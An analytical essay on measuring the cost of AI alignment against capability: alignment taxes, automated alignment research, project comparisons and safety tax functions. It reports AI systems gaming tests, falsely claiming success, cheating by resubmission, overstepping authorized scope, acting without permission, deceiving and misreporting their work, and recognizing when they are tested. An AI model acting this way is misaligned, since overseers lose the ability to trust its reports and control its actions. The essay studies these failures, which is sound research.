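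The angle α depends on the choice of capability score, because Young defines the capability direction as the one that most increases a particular score. For Bai and colleagues' large models, scores on tests without examples in the prompt rose with alignment training, which would suggest an angle below 90°, while scores with examples would suggest an angle of about 90°. Young doesn't measure the angle in any real network and proposes doing so as future work. Young's model also covers only small changes to a network and only the network's average behavior, and Young expects the tax to be higher for safety against deliberate attacks.

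Even a precisely measured angle wouldn't give a difficulty ratio, because safety, capability and B are all distances in the internal space of one trained network. None of them depends on how long researchers took to learn which way to move the network. Young takes the safety direction as given and regards specifying it correctly as the harder problem.

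## Capable models as tools for alignment research

Learning how to change a network to make it safer takes research, and some of that research requires capable models. The cost of alignment therefore depends on how far capability work has already gone, and money spent on capability also supports alignment.

### What researchers use the models for

Some alignment researchers need capable models to study. A model too weak to reason about its own training can't pretend to be aligned to avoid being changed, so nobody could study that behavior until models capable of that reasoning existed. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that several ideas about deception and oversight began as theory and became testable as models improved.

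Capable models can also help people evaluate work they can't judge alone. A reviewer might have one model break a long argument into parts, or have two models argue for opposite answers. The limits of these forms of scalable oversight are unclear. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could assess new string theory research this way, however much AI help they had.

The most ambitious use of capable models is as alignment researchers. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike proposed reducing the work by aligning only a system capable enough to make more alignment progress than people can. That system could then help with the rest.

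Carlsmith used to judge the difficulty of alignment by imagining people solving it without help from AI, and now thinks this was "the wrong question". If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build a safe AI alignment researcher, because that is no harder. But they might be able to build the AI researcher even if they could never align a superintelligence on their own.

He notes that we already assume AI help when we think about capability, since hardly anyone imagines people building superintelligence without it. A difficulty ratio should therefore allow the same kind of help for both alignment and capability. Dividing the difficulty of unaided alignment by the difficulty of AI-assisted capability would make alignment look harder partly because only capability researchers had help.

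### Automated research on ten failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (first released under the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*), tested how much alignment research AI agents can already do. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would fix ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models.

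| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes otherwise |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure |
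| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal and neglects what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and five others then worked in parallel and shared their results. Each of the five proposed a method and described it in writing before seeing any results. After an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents could keep trying new methods for up to 48 hours, but they weren't allowed to use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

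A separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

Chen and colleagues combined these with a geometric mean, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, math or instruction following. The agents were therefore looking for more alignment at roughly the same capability. This is close to what is needed to measure the difficulty ratio, although three tests cover only a small part of capability.

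The agents succeeded on all ten failures. Their top methods also improved scores on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehavior, the trained models behaved better on almost every failure.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

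Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed. The agents' score was also the highest from roughly 150 methods, and because the scores are noisy, picking the highest exaggerates how good that method is. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether agents or people have better ideas, and better evidence that trying many ideas has become easy. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

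Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage fees, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost $128, compared with up to $1,200 for one human idea. The $128 excludes the chips, the literature survey and the work of choosing and validating the benchmarks. Still, once good benchmarks exist for a failure, finding a way to reduce it now seems to take little money and very little human time.

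Chen and colleagues also tested a case closer to how a developer might use these agents, where a model helps align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt, out of more than 50, used about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The 7-point gap doesn't measure the full effect of Anthropic's alignment training, because the early version had already received some alignment training and the score covered only the same ten failures.

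Other work from 2026 supports the same conclusion. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak with little human help. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) applied agents to scalable oversight and reports that they outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

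In all of these studies, the agents had a score to improve. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, so agents would have no score to optimize. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. If each of the 150 trials took three days instead of half an hour, five agents would need 90 days, compared with 15 hours. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

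### The order of the work

If AI assistants can speed up research, the difficulty ratio depends on how much of the work is done before they are available. In an invented example that counts only people's time, alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years without AI help. Capability takes 500 researcher-years to reach an AI research assistant and 1,000 more to reach the target system. The assistant then makes each researcher five times as productive.

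If the assistant speeds up both fields, capability takes 500 + 1,000/5 = 700 researcher-years. If it speeds up only alignment, capability takes 1,500. Alignment takes 1,000 if researchers finish it before the assistant exists, and 200 if they do it all afterwards.

| When alignment work happens | Ratio if the assistant helps both fields | Ratio if it helps only alignment |
|---|---|---|
| All before the assistant | 1,000/700 = 1.43 | 1,000/1,500 = 0.67 |
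| Half before, half after | 600/700 = 0.86 | 600/1,500 = 0.40 |
| All after the assistant | 200/700 = 0.29 | 200/1,500 = 0.13 |

When the assistant helps both fields, alignment is harder than capability on the first schedule and much easier on the last, so the ratio is defined only once a schedule is specified. Always using the schedule that takes the least total effort would give a single ratio, 0.29 in this case, but developers might not follow that schedule, and it might not be safe.

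The last row also depends on the overly optimistic assumption that all alignment work can wait for the assistant. Researchers must first make the assistant trustworthy enough to use, without its help. If that takes 200 of the 1,000 researcher-years, alignment takes 200 + 800/5 = 360 researcher-years, and the ratio is 0.51 when the assistant helps both fields. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this early work consists mostly of experiments like those researchers already do. If it requires major conceptual advances instead, people may have to make them with little AI help.

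### The cost of the assistant

In the table, the 500 researcher-years spent developing the assistant count as capability work. But if researchers use the assistant for alignment, some of those years could arguably count as alignment work. This choice makes a large difference to the ratio in the case where the assistant helps both fields and all alignment work waits until it is available.

| How the 500 is counted | Alignment | Capability | Ratio |
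|---|---|---|---|
| All as capability | 200 | 700 | 0.29 |
| Half each | 450 | 450 | 1 |
| All as alignment | 700 | 200 | 3.5 |

If the developer would have built the assistant anyway on the way to the target system, alignment adds only 200 to the total. If a developer builds a model specifically for alignment research, the extra resources that model requires count toward alignment.

Another option is to count the assistant's time as a cost of alignment, as Chen and colleagues do at $4 an hour. Part of that price presumably pays for training the model, but Anthropic could double the price without making alignment any harder.

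### Whether alignment can wait

In the example where the assistant helps both fields, waiting reduces the total work from 1,700 researcher-years to 900. Waiting would also let researchers study advanced systems directly, and alignment would probably attract more money and talent once the danger was close.

Soares doubts there will be time to use capable models for alignment research. He expects a few years at most between the first fledgling AGI and systems too dangerous to get wrong. Several groups may make the same discoveries at around the same time, the key ideas may be published or stolen, and excited developers may persuade themselves that it's safe to go on. If alignment also involves long steps that must be done in sequence, hiring more people at that point wouldn't get it done in time.

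This objection holds even when the difficulty ratio is low. Suppose 100 people work on capability in the example. Once the assistant exists, they have 200 researcher-years of work left and finish in two years. Alignment also has 200 researcher-years left, so it would need another 100 people with equally good assistants to finish at the same time. With only 10 people, it would take 20 years and finish 18 years after capability, even though the difficulty ratio is 0.29.

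An assistant that speeds up only alignment helps a great deal. The capability team still needs ten more years, and 20 people could finish alignment in that time. Slowing capability work could have a similar effect. Carlsmith thinks such restraint would remain extremely important even if automated alignment research worked, because rushing to do a lot of it during an explosion in AI capability would be very dangerous.

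One reply to Soares is that AI could shorten the long sequential steps, because thinking much faster might help where adding people doesn't. Carlsmith notes that experiments on AI models can run at computer speed, unlike most experiments in biology. The reply is weaker if the slow part is forming new concepts, since nobody has yet shown that AI can reliably form them for alignment.

Leike questions whether alignment has to be solved in one attempt. He argues that developers can adjust their safeguards step by step as models improve, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. Alignment work would then alternate with capability work, as in the middle row of the schedule table. This would work as long as developers notice failures and can still recover from them.

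### Whether people can check the results

An assistant might also speed up capability more than alignment, because alignment research is harder to check. But Leike said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that for many tasks, including alignment research, judging work is easier than producing it. People could then have AI systems produce a lot of research and keep the good parts. Critics reply that training a system to produce research that people approve of also rewards mistakes that people can't spot.

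Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) develop the critics' case in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Alignment researchers can't safely find out whether a powerful system will misbehave by giving it the chance to do serious harm. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests for honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well it applies to the real system. People may be systematically bad at making these judgments, in which case AI systems trained on human feedback would learn the same mistakes.

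Combining the evidence is a problem even when each piece is sound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but 20% if they all rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. AI systems that do research may be especially likely to make the same mistakes if they share the same training.

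Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI mistakes to look unfamiliar. For example, an agent that writes a test for another model might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to that model that it was being tested. They cite company reports that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Science has often recovered from bad judgment because later experiments exposed the errors, but there may be no later experiments if the error is deploying a dangerous system.

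Chen and colleagues' results don't refute this argument. The researchers chose their ten failures partly because they could use benchmarks, rather than people's open-ended judgment, to tell whether a method worked. Even so, they caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance.

The best reply to the checking argument starts from the fact that much alignment research is ordinary experimental science. Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate that part about as well as physics or biology. He is more worried about conceptual work, such as developing threat models and overall safety arguments, which people can check only by thinking and arguing about it. He suggests automating the experimental part first and using it to improve methods for checking the conceptual work. For instance, researchers could give physicists who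 don't know string theory an AI model that hasn't seen some recent results in the field, and test which forms of oversight help the physicists reproduce those results.

*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* adds that other fields have the same difficulty. An automated researcher working on Alzheimer's needs feedback on its proposals before anyone can know whether they cure the disease. In machine learning, a rising benchmark score may not mean a model is more useful. AI companies therefore have commercial reasons to get better at training and evaluating automated researchers, and their methods may also help alignment.

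This is a good reason to doubt that alignment research is uniquely hard to automate, but the stakes still differ. A capability team that trusts a bad result usually wastes some time and money, while an alignment team that does so could release a dangerous system. Carlsmith accepts this and adds that companies may solve the evaluation problem too late. Experiments can also improve the evidence without settling how to weigh it all, and that weighing is what most concerns Bowkis and colleagues.

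The schedule example shows how this dispute affects the ratio. Suppose the assistant speeds up all capability work but only 60% of alignment work, because people can't check its output well enough to use it for the rest. If all alignment work waits for the assistant, it takes 400 + 600/5 = 520 researcher-years, and the ratio is 0.74 instead of 0.29. If the assistant can't help with alignment at all, the ratio is 1.43 whether or not researchers wait.

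The 60% is invented, and the true share may be hard to find out. If people accept alignment work that contains undetected errors, they could record 520 researcher-years and stop before the work is finished. The measured ratio would then be too low, and they might not learn this until the system failed.

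## Comparing an aligned project with an unaligned one

The incremental ratio of 30/100 in the earlier cost table doesn't require splitting shared costs, because it compares the total costs of two projects, one that builds an aligned system and one that builds a similar system but ignores alignment. To apply this comparison to real AI, we have to specify what each project builds and what it starts with.

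### Yudkowsky's two projects

*Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) compares two imagined projects that have the same ideas and discoveries about AGI capabilities, and similar computing resources. The first is a responsible project that builds an aligned advanced AI. It hurries where it can, but stays careful enough to keep its probability of success above 25%. The second cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned, "unlimited" superintelligence. Yudkowsky proposes that the responsible project will ordinarily need at least 50% more serial time than the other, or two years more, whichever is less.

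He wrote it for people who accept the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, but who doubt that an aligned project would take much longer than an unaligned one.

Because of the words "whichever is less", the proposition doesn't state a fixed ratio. If the corner-cutting project takes T years, the responsible one must take at least T + min(0.5T, 2) years for the proposition to be true.

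| Corner-cutting project | Responsible project, at least | Ratio of total times | Extra time / corner-cutting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 years | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 years | 6 years | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 years | 12 years | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 20 years | 22 years | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The last column is the incremental difficulty ratio, measured in time. It is always 1 less than the ratio of total times, and the two are easy to confuse when someone says alignment has "a ratio of 1.5".

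These figures are also minimums, so people who expect the responsible project to take 1.5 times as long and people who expect it to take five times as long would both agree with the proposition. The two-year clause makes most sense as a claim about a race. If a careless rival finishes two years earlier, it may not matter whether those two years are half of the total time or a tenth.

The 25% condition is a low bar by the standards of ordinary engineering, where a team that fails can usually try again. If each attempt took six years and had a 25% chance of success, a team would need four attempts on average, or 24 years. A project that loses control of a superintelligence probably gets no second attempt. A project with a 25% chance of producing an aligned system after six years is therefore hard to compare with one that reliably produces an unaligned system.

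### The engineering analogies

Yudkowsky's main argument is that 50% more time would be unremarkable in other kinds of engineering. He lists several demands that commonly add that much, including avoiding even one catastrophic failure, behaving correctly in new conditions that nobody can test in advance, and withstanding strong forces. According to a side comment on the Arbital copy of his page, a system with two or more of these demands would usually take at least 50% longer.

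His examples vary in how well they support this. He says NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. But the time a project takes need not rise in proportion to its cost, since many reviewers can work at once. The total cost also depends on how much of the program needs such care. If one line in 200 needed it, the program would cost about 50% more, and if one line in 2,000 did, it would cost about 5% more.

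Some of the other comparisons change the product as well as the safety standard. A nuclear plant that doesn't melt down is harder to build than a coal plant, but some of that gap would remain even if nobody cared about meltdowns, because they are different machines. Yudkowsky also says that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. That may be true, but much of this spending is on capability, because a rocket that explodes doesn't deliver its cargo. A misaligned superintelligence, by contrast, would work very well while pursuing the wrong goal.

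Encryption seems to be his best analogy. An amateur's system can scramble and unscramble a message just as a professional's does, and its weakness appears only when a skilled attacker tries to break it. The insecure version is a finished product that works in ordinary use, so we can ask how much longer the secure version took to build. He doesn't give a figure for this, and he qualifies most of his estimates with "probably".

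Yudkowsky's account of where the time would go is a better argument. A project that doesn't understand its AI system deeply can't know in advance which part will fail, so it has to overbuild everything. It might need a second AI system to inspect the first, and people to approve every major action, even if the system could go faster without them. It would also have to stop and investigate surprises that a careless project would patch. Yudkowsky expects that one of the important ideas in any project's plan will take 500% more work than planned or require solving a deep problem.

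Much of Yudkowsky's argument assumes that safety work has to be done separately for every part of a system. Deep learning is a partial counterexample, because RLHF changes the behavior of a whole network in one stage of training, using a small share of the total compute. If all alignment worked that way, 50% would be far too high. But InstructGPT met only a modest standard, and he is concerned with a system powerful enough that one failure could be final. People who cite RLHF's low compute use against him are partly disagreeing with him about which standard matters.

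He also argues that people habitually underestimate how long projects take. In an experiment he recalls, students gave nearly identical forecasts for the best case and the average case, and the actual outcome was usually slightly worse than their worst case. This is a good reason to expect the responsible project to be late, but the careless project should be late too. If the responsible project is planned for 5 years and the careless one for 4, and both take 50% longer than planned, they finish in 7.5 and 6 years. The ratio stays at 1.25, though the gap grows from 1 year to 1.5.

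The ratio rises only if alignment runs further over its estimate than capability does. Yudkowsky thinks new AI problems are especially easy to underestimate, citing the story of early researchers who assigned computer vision to two undergraduates for a summer. He says an AGI might solve problems like vision as a by-product of its intelligence, but given the orthogonality thesis it wouldn't solve alignment that way. This is plausible, but it depends on a view about alignment in particular. General experience with late projects doesn't show that alignment would overrun more than capability.

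### Waiting for 95% confidence

Another proposal calls the following ratio the alignment tax:

years to build aligned AGI if humanity waits until it is more than 95% confident of safety / years to build AGI in the world as it exists today.

A value of 1 means that waiting for confidence adds no time. The proposal puts machine learning researchers who dismiss the problem at about 1, leading AI companies at about 1.1 to 1.5, and many researchers at places like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at 2 or more. These are one person's guesses at what each group's views imply. Counting only the added time, the values are about 0, 0.1 to 0.5, and 1 or more.

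The confidence level is much stricter than Yudkowsky's. His responsible project can have up to a 75% chance of failing, while this one must have less than a 5% chance. As an invented example, suppose that each halving of the risk takes six months of work. Cutting the risk from 75% to 5% takes about four halvings, or two more years. A responsible project that needed 6 years to reach Yudkowsky's standard would then need 8. Compared with a corner-cutting project that takes 4 years, the ratio would rise from 1.5 to 2 without any change in people's views about how hard alignment is.

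The two percentages also describe different things, because a project can have a good chance of success before anyone has the evidence to be confident in it. Waiting for confidence includes the time needed to test the system, interpret the results and persuade people. It is unclear whose confidence counts. Someone who already thinks any likely AGI would be safe meets the condition today and gets a ratio of 1, while someone who thinks no evidence could justify 95% confidence would get an infinite ratio. If humanity became confident by mistake, the wait would end early and the ratio would be low.

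The denominator also includes some alignment work, because AI companies already employ safety staff, train their models to follow instructions and sometimes delay releases. Suppose capability alone would take 10 years, the alignment work already under way adds 2, and reaching 95% confidence would add 3 more. The proposal's ratio is then 15/12, or 1.25, but comparing with a project that ignored alignment gives 15/10, or 1.5. If companies became more careful, the denominator would grow and the proposal's ratio would fall toward 1, even though alignment would be just as hard.

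A world that waits for 95% confidence would probably differ from ours in other ways. It would need a way to stop impatient developers, and investors might put less money into chips if they expected a long wait. Capability research would then take longer, and the numerator would include a delay unrelated to the difficulty of alignment.

Another problem is that the ratio rises as AGI gets closer if both times are measured from the present. If AGI is 10 years away and aligned AGI is 13, the ratio is 1.3. Five years later, if both forecasts hold, the figures are 5 and 8 and the ratio is 1.6. With one year left, it is 4. The problems haven't become harder, and the gap is three years throughout. Measuring from a fixed start date would solve this, as would reporting the gap in years, which Yudkowsky's two-year clause does.

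### Leike's three taxes

Yudkowsky's projects and the 95% proposal both concern AGI that doesn't exist yet. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* starts from existing language models and separates three costs:

- A performance tax is what the aligned model loses compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and money that go into aligning it, including researchers, compute and payments to people who give feedback.
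- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one.

Leike's rough guess is that developing InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. By that guess, the ratio of alignment cost to capability cost was 0.05 to 0.2 for the standard of alignment that InstructGPT met. He adds that most of the alignment cost doesn't depend on model size, and that aligning a model ten times smaller or larger would have taken a similar effort. If so, the ratio depends mostly on how much the base model cost to develop. The table sets GPT-3's cost at 100 and applies his guess to models that cost a tenth as much and ten times as much.

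| Cost of the pretrained model | Cost of alignment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 to 20 | 0.5 to 2 |
| 100 | 5 to 20 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 5 to 20 | 0.005 to 0.02 |

On these figures, alignment might be harder than capability for the small model, but it costs only 0.5% to 2% as much as capability for the large one, even though the alignment team does the same work in both cases. Leike doubts that developers would do the same alignment work for both models. When a model costs more, a company has reason to spend more on aligning it, for example by hiring a larger team. The ratio of alignment spending to capability spending would then partly reflect how much the company chose to spend on alignment.

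The same kind of alignment work also gets faster with practice. For GPT-3, the process took OpenAI about nine months, from collecting prompts and examples through training to human evaluation. By the end of 2022, the company could produce what Leike calls "a pretty good model" within three months, because it could reuse data and code. Both figures are time-to-deployment taxes, but the larger one includes time spent building things for the first time. Leike warns against extrapolating this trend, since more capable models will eventually need different techniques, such as scalable oversight, and developers were still building the tools for that in 2022.

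He also considers a solution that works at every level of capability. It would only have to be found once, and he would count that work toward AGI and not toward today's models, since they don't need it. The ratio would then depend on how many systems use the solution. If finding it took 100 units of work and making each system capable took 50 (invented figures), the ratio would be 2 for a single system and 0.2 for ten.

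### Converting lost performance into compute

We first measure the performance tax as a difference in test scores, which we can't add to a development cost. Leike suggests measuring how much more compute the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one when answering questions. One method is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and a program or person keeps the best. If the aligned model always needs two answers to match one from the unaligned model, it uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100%.

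His next example contains a small error. He says that if the model needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, the tax is 4 × 10%, or 40%. But the model would have written one answer to each of those tasks anyway. For every 100 tasks, it now writes 130 answers (90 + 40) instead of 100, so the tax is 30%. His first example correctly excludes the answer the model would have written anyway, counting best-of-2 on every task as a 100% tax rather than 200%.

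The conversion puts lost performance into the same unit as the other parts of the tax, but only if extra attempts can recover the loss. The tax is infinite for tasks that need an ability alignment training has completely removed, and negative for tasks where the training raises the score.

Unlike a development tax, a performance tax also recurs each time someone uses the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model costs 100 to develop, alignment adds 10, and the aligned model uses 30% more compute than the unaligned one. If running the unaligned model would cost 20 over its lifetime, alignment costs 10 + 6 = 16 on a base of 120, a ratio of 0.13. If running it would cost 400, alignment costs 10 + 120 = 130 on a base of 500, a ratio of 0.26. Anyone who includes running costs in the definition therefore has to specify how much people will use the system.

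Leike thinks a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a commercial product, because customers could move to a cheaper rival. He thinks a much larger tax might be tolerable for an AI system that does alignment research. Suppose the alignment work for a new model would need compute worth 1% of that model's development cost if there were no tax on the system doing the work. A 1,000% tax would make that system eleven times as expensive to run, but the alignment work would still cost only 11% of the model's development cost, a ratio of 0.11.

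The calculation assumes that the tax on the next generation of models isn't much higher than on the current one. If it is, the taxes compound. Suppose each newly aligned model does the alignment research for its successor, and the compute this research needs doubles with each generation because the taxed models are less and less efficient. The research would then rise from 11% of a new model's development cost to 22%, 44% and then 88%. These figures are invented, but they show how a small ratio could become a large one after three more generations.

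Leike thinks that if one discovery could solve alignment for good, the comparison with capability would stop mattering, and the outcome would depend on whether humanity could raise enough money to pay for the discovery before it was too late. Humanity might fund a solution that cost ten times as much as building the AI, or fail to fund one that cost a tenth as much.

### Whether the projects differ only in alignment

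Comparing two projects shows the extra time alignment takes only if the projects match in everything else. Yudkowsky's projects differ in capability, since the responsible one builds an "advanced AI" and the careless one builds an unlimited superintelligence. He notes that cautious programmers would have to do extra work for functions that the careless project gets by letting its system improve itself. Suppose the careless project reaches the responsible project's level of capability after 3 years and superintelligence after 4, while the responsible project takes 6. The ratio is 1.5 as Yudkowsky defines it, but 2 if both projects stop at the same capability. If self-improvement were very fast, the careless project would reach both levels at nearly the same time, and the mismatch would hardly matter.

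The 95% proposal calls both systems "AGI", but a cautious world might choose a weaker design because it is easier to check. Leike's comparison is better matched because the aligned model starts as a copy of the unaligned one, and the performance tax measures any capability it loses.

Yudkowsky's comparison is harder to apply when alignment work also makes a model more useful. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to pretrained models of similar size, and Leike thinks they probably still would if OpenAI used much more compute to produce the pretrained models' answers. A company that did no alignment work would therefore have little to sell. The comparison still makes sense, because Yudkowsky's careless project only has to finish. But he also assumes that both projects have similar computing resources, and a company without a product might not be able to pay for them.

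In practice, then, an aligned project usually competes with a less aligned one. OpenAI released DALL·E 2, its image generator, with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The measures blocked some legitimate uses, and more people adopted the competitors, although Leike points out that the products differed in other ways. Comparing them could at best measure the disadvantage created by the additional safety measures, and would leave out any disadvantage created by what the competitors did to make their own models behave well.

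The assumption of shared ideas causes a subtler problem. Suppose alignment researchers publish a training method that also speeds up capability work. To use invented figures again, the careless project takes 4 years with the method and the responsible one takes 6, so the ratio is 1.5. If the careless project had lacked the method, it would have taken 5 years, and the ratio would be 1.2. The higher ratio includes all the time that alignment adds but leaves out the year that alignment research saved the careless project.

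The right ratio depends on the question. For a developer choosing between the two projects today, the relevant figure is 1.5, because the method is available to both. Someone measuring how much time the whole pursuit of alignment has added should also count the year it saved. Yudkowsky's wording allows either ratio, because he gives the projects the same ideas "in the field of AGI capabilities". Applying it requires deciding whether a method like RLHF belongs to that field, and comparing whole projects was supposed to avoid that labeling problem.

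### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a capable model it had planned to release in October, because it judged that the model wasn't aligned enough. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, internal tests had found the model better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, and turned to outside tools even when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it was more deceptive and didn't always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" and that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment.

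The trade-off Jain described is partly between two kinds of alignment. GPT-6.1 showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* describes as including a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. If capability is what a system can do when it tries, a model that gives up on a task it could finish has an alignment problem, and some of the improvement in GPT-6.1 was in alignment. OpenAI found it difficult to make the model persistent without also making it overstep.

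The episode also suggests that a developer can lose alignment it has already worked to achieve. OpenAI had tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they were authorized to act on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The next version of Astra failed partly because it didn't stay within scope, though not necessarily on the same test.

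The length of the delay may be a poor measure of how much effort alignment took. OpenAI announced the decision on September 28 and released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later, on November 17 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The public waited 17 to 47 days longer than it would have for an October launch.

That figure could be too high or too low. Before the announcement, OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable systems because of separate security incidents, and it resumed only after cutting off their internet access, so part of the wait may have been unrelated to GPT-6.1's failings. Some of the time probably went into capability, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. But OpenAI may also have put many more people and chips than usual on the problem, which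 a count of days would leave out. The money spent on GPT-6.1 isn't a good measure either. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions, so most of that money wasn't wasted.

It is also hard to tell whether GPT-6.2 reached the standard that GPT-6.1 missed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Honest reporting was one of the things GPT-6.1 had failed on. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and thezvi argues that the more a model does this, the more misleading its test scores become. If that's right, getting the model past OpenAI's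 bar may have taken less work than making it equally well behaved in use would have.

To let readers estimate the alignment effort in this episode, OpenAI would have to publish the tests and pass marks it used, along with both models' scores. It would also have to publish both models' results on the same capability tests, so that readers could separate progress in alignment from other progress. Readers would also need the staff time, compute and calendar time spent between the two models, with the pause listed separately and some account of training that served both alignment and capability. Dividing the alignment part by the effort spent developing GPT-6.1 would then give a ratio. It would measure the effort of getting from GPT-6.1's level of alignment to OpenAI's bar for release, excluding the alignment work already done on GPT-6.1 and earlier models.

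## Ratios that vary with capability level, and ratios of progress

OpenAI's effort to get from GPT-6.1 Astra to a releasable model reflects only one stage of AI development. Later systems may need more alignment work or less, so a ratio for one stage may not hold for others. Alternatives are to work out a separate ratio for each level of capability or to compare how fast alignment and capability are improving.

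### Safety tax functions

Some people talk about solving alignment, after which spending on it could stop, while others talk about a safety tax, as if safety would always need some share of resources. In 2024, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed treating these seemingly conflicting views as special cases of a curve he calls a safety tax function. For each capability level C of a dangerous technology, the curve gives S, the level of safety needed to avert the risk.

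For a "once-and-done" problem, the curve flattens after someone finds a solution. Fire-resistant materials, for example, also protect buildings much larger than people first had in mind. For an ongoing problem such as computer security, the curve keeps climbing, because new infrastructure gives attackers new ways in. Many problems are a mixture of the two. For example, error-correcting codes solve the problem of noisy signals but make communication slightly less efficient forever.

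Cotton-Barratt suggests measuring both axes by investment, in dollars or researcher-months. Level 1,000 is then the capability that an investment of 1,000 would normally produce. Because both axes have the same unit and a true zero, S/C is a proper ratio at every point on the curve. The examples below show S/C for three invented safety problems.

| Capability investment | One-time solution costing 50 | Ongoing cost of 10% | 50 plus 2% |
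|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

The one-time problem requires five times as much investment as the ongoing one when capability investment is 100, but a twentieth as much when capability investment is 10,000. Only the ongoing problem has a ratio we can state without giving a capability level.

### Average and marginal ratios

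The ratios in the table are averages, meaning total safety investment so far divided by total capability investment so far. The marginal ratio is the extra safety investment that one more unit of capability investment requires. In the mixed case S = 50 + 0.02C, so the average ratio is 0.02 + 50/C, while the marginal ratio is 0.02 at every level. At a capability investment of 100, the average is 26 times the marginal ratio, so someone who used the average to budget for the next step would set aside far too much.

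The average ratio rises when the marginal ratio is above it and falls when the marginal ratio is below it, just as a student's average mark rises only when a new mark is higher than the average. The two ratios are equal where the average reaches a smooth peak.

Cotton-Barratt expects the ratio to peak in the middle for most dangerous technologies, though it doesn't for any of the invented problems. The ratio starts low because a powerless technology needs little safety work. At technological maturity, when nothing important is left to discover about capability or safety, it settles at a constant value, the asymptote. Before then, developers also have to do the remaining safety research, which usually pushes the ratio above its final value. There could also be several peaks, or none if the safety research is finished before the technology is made efficient.

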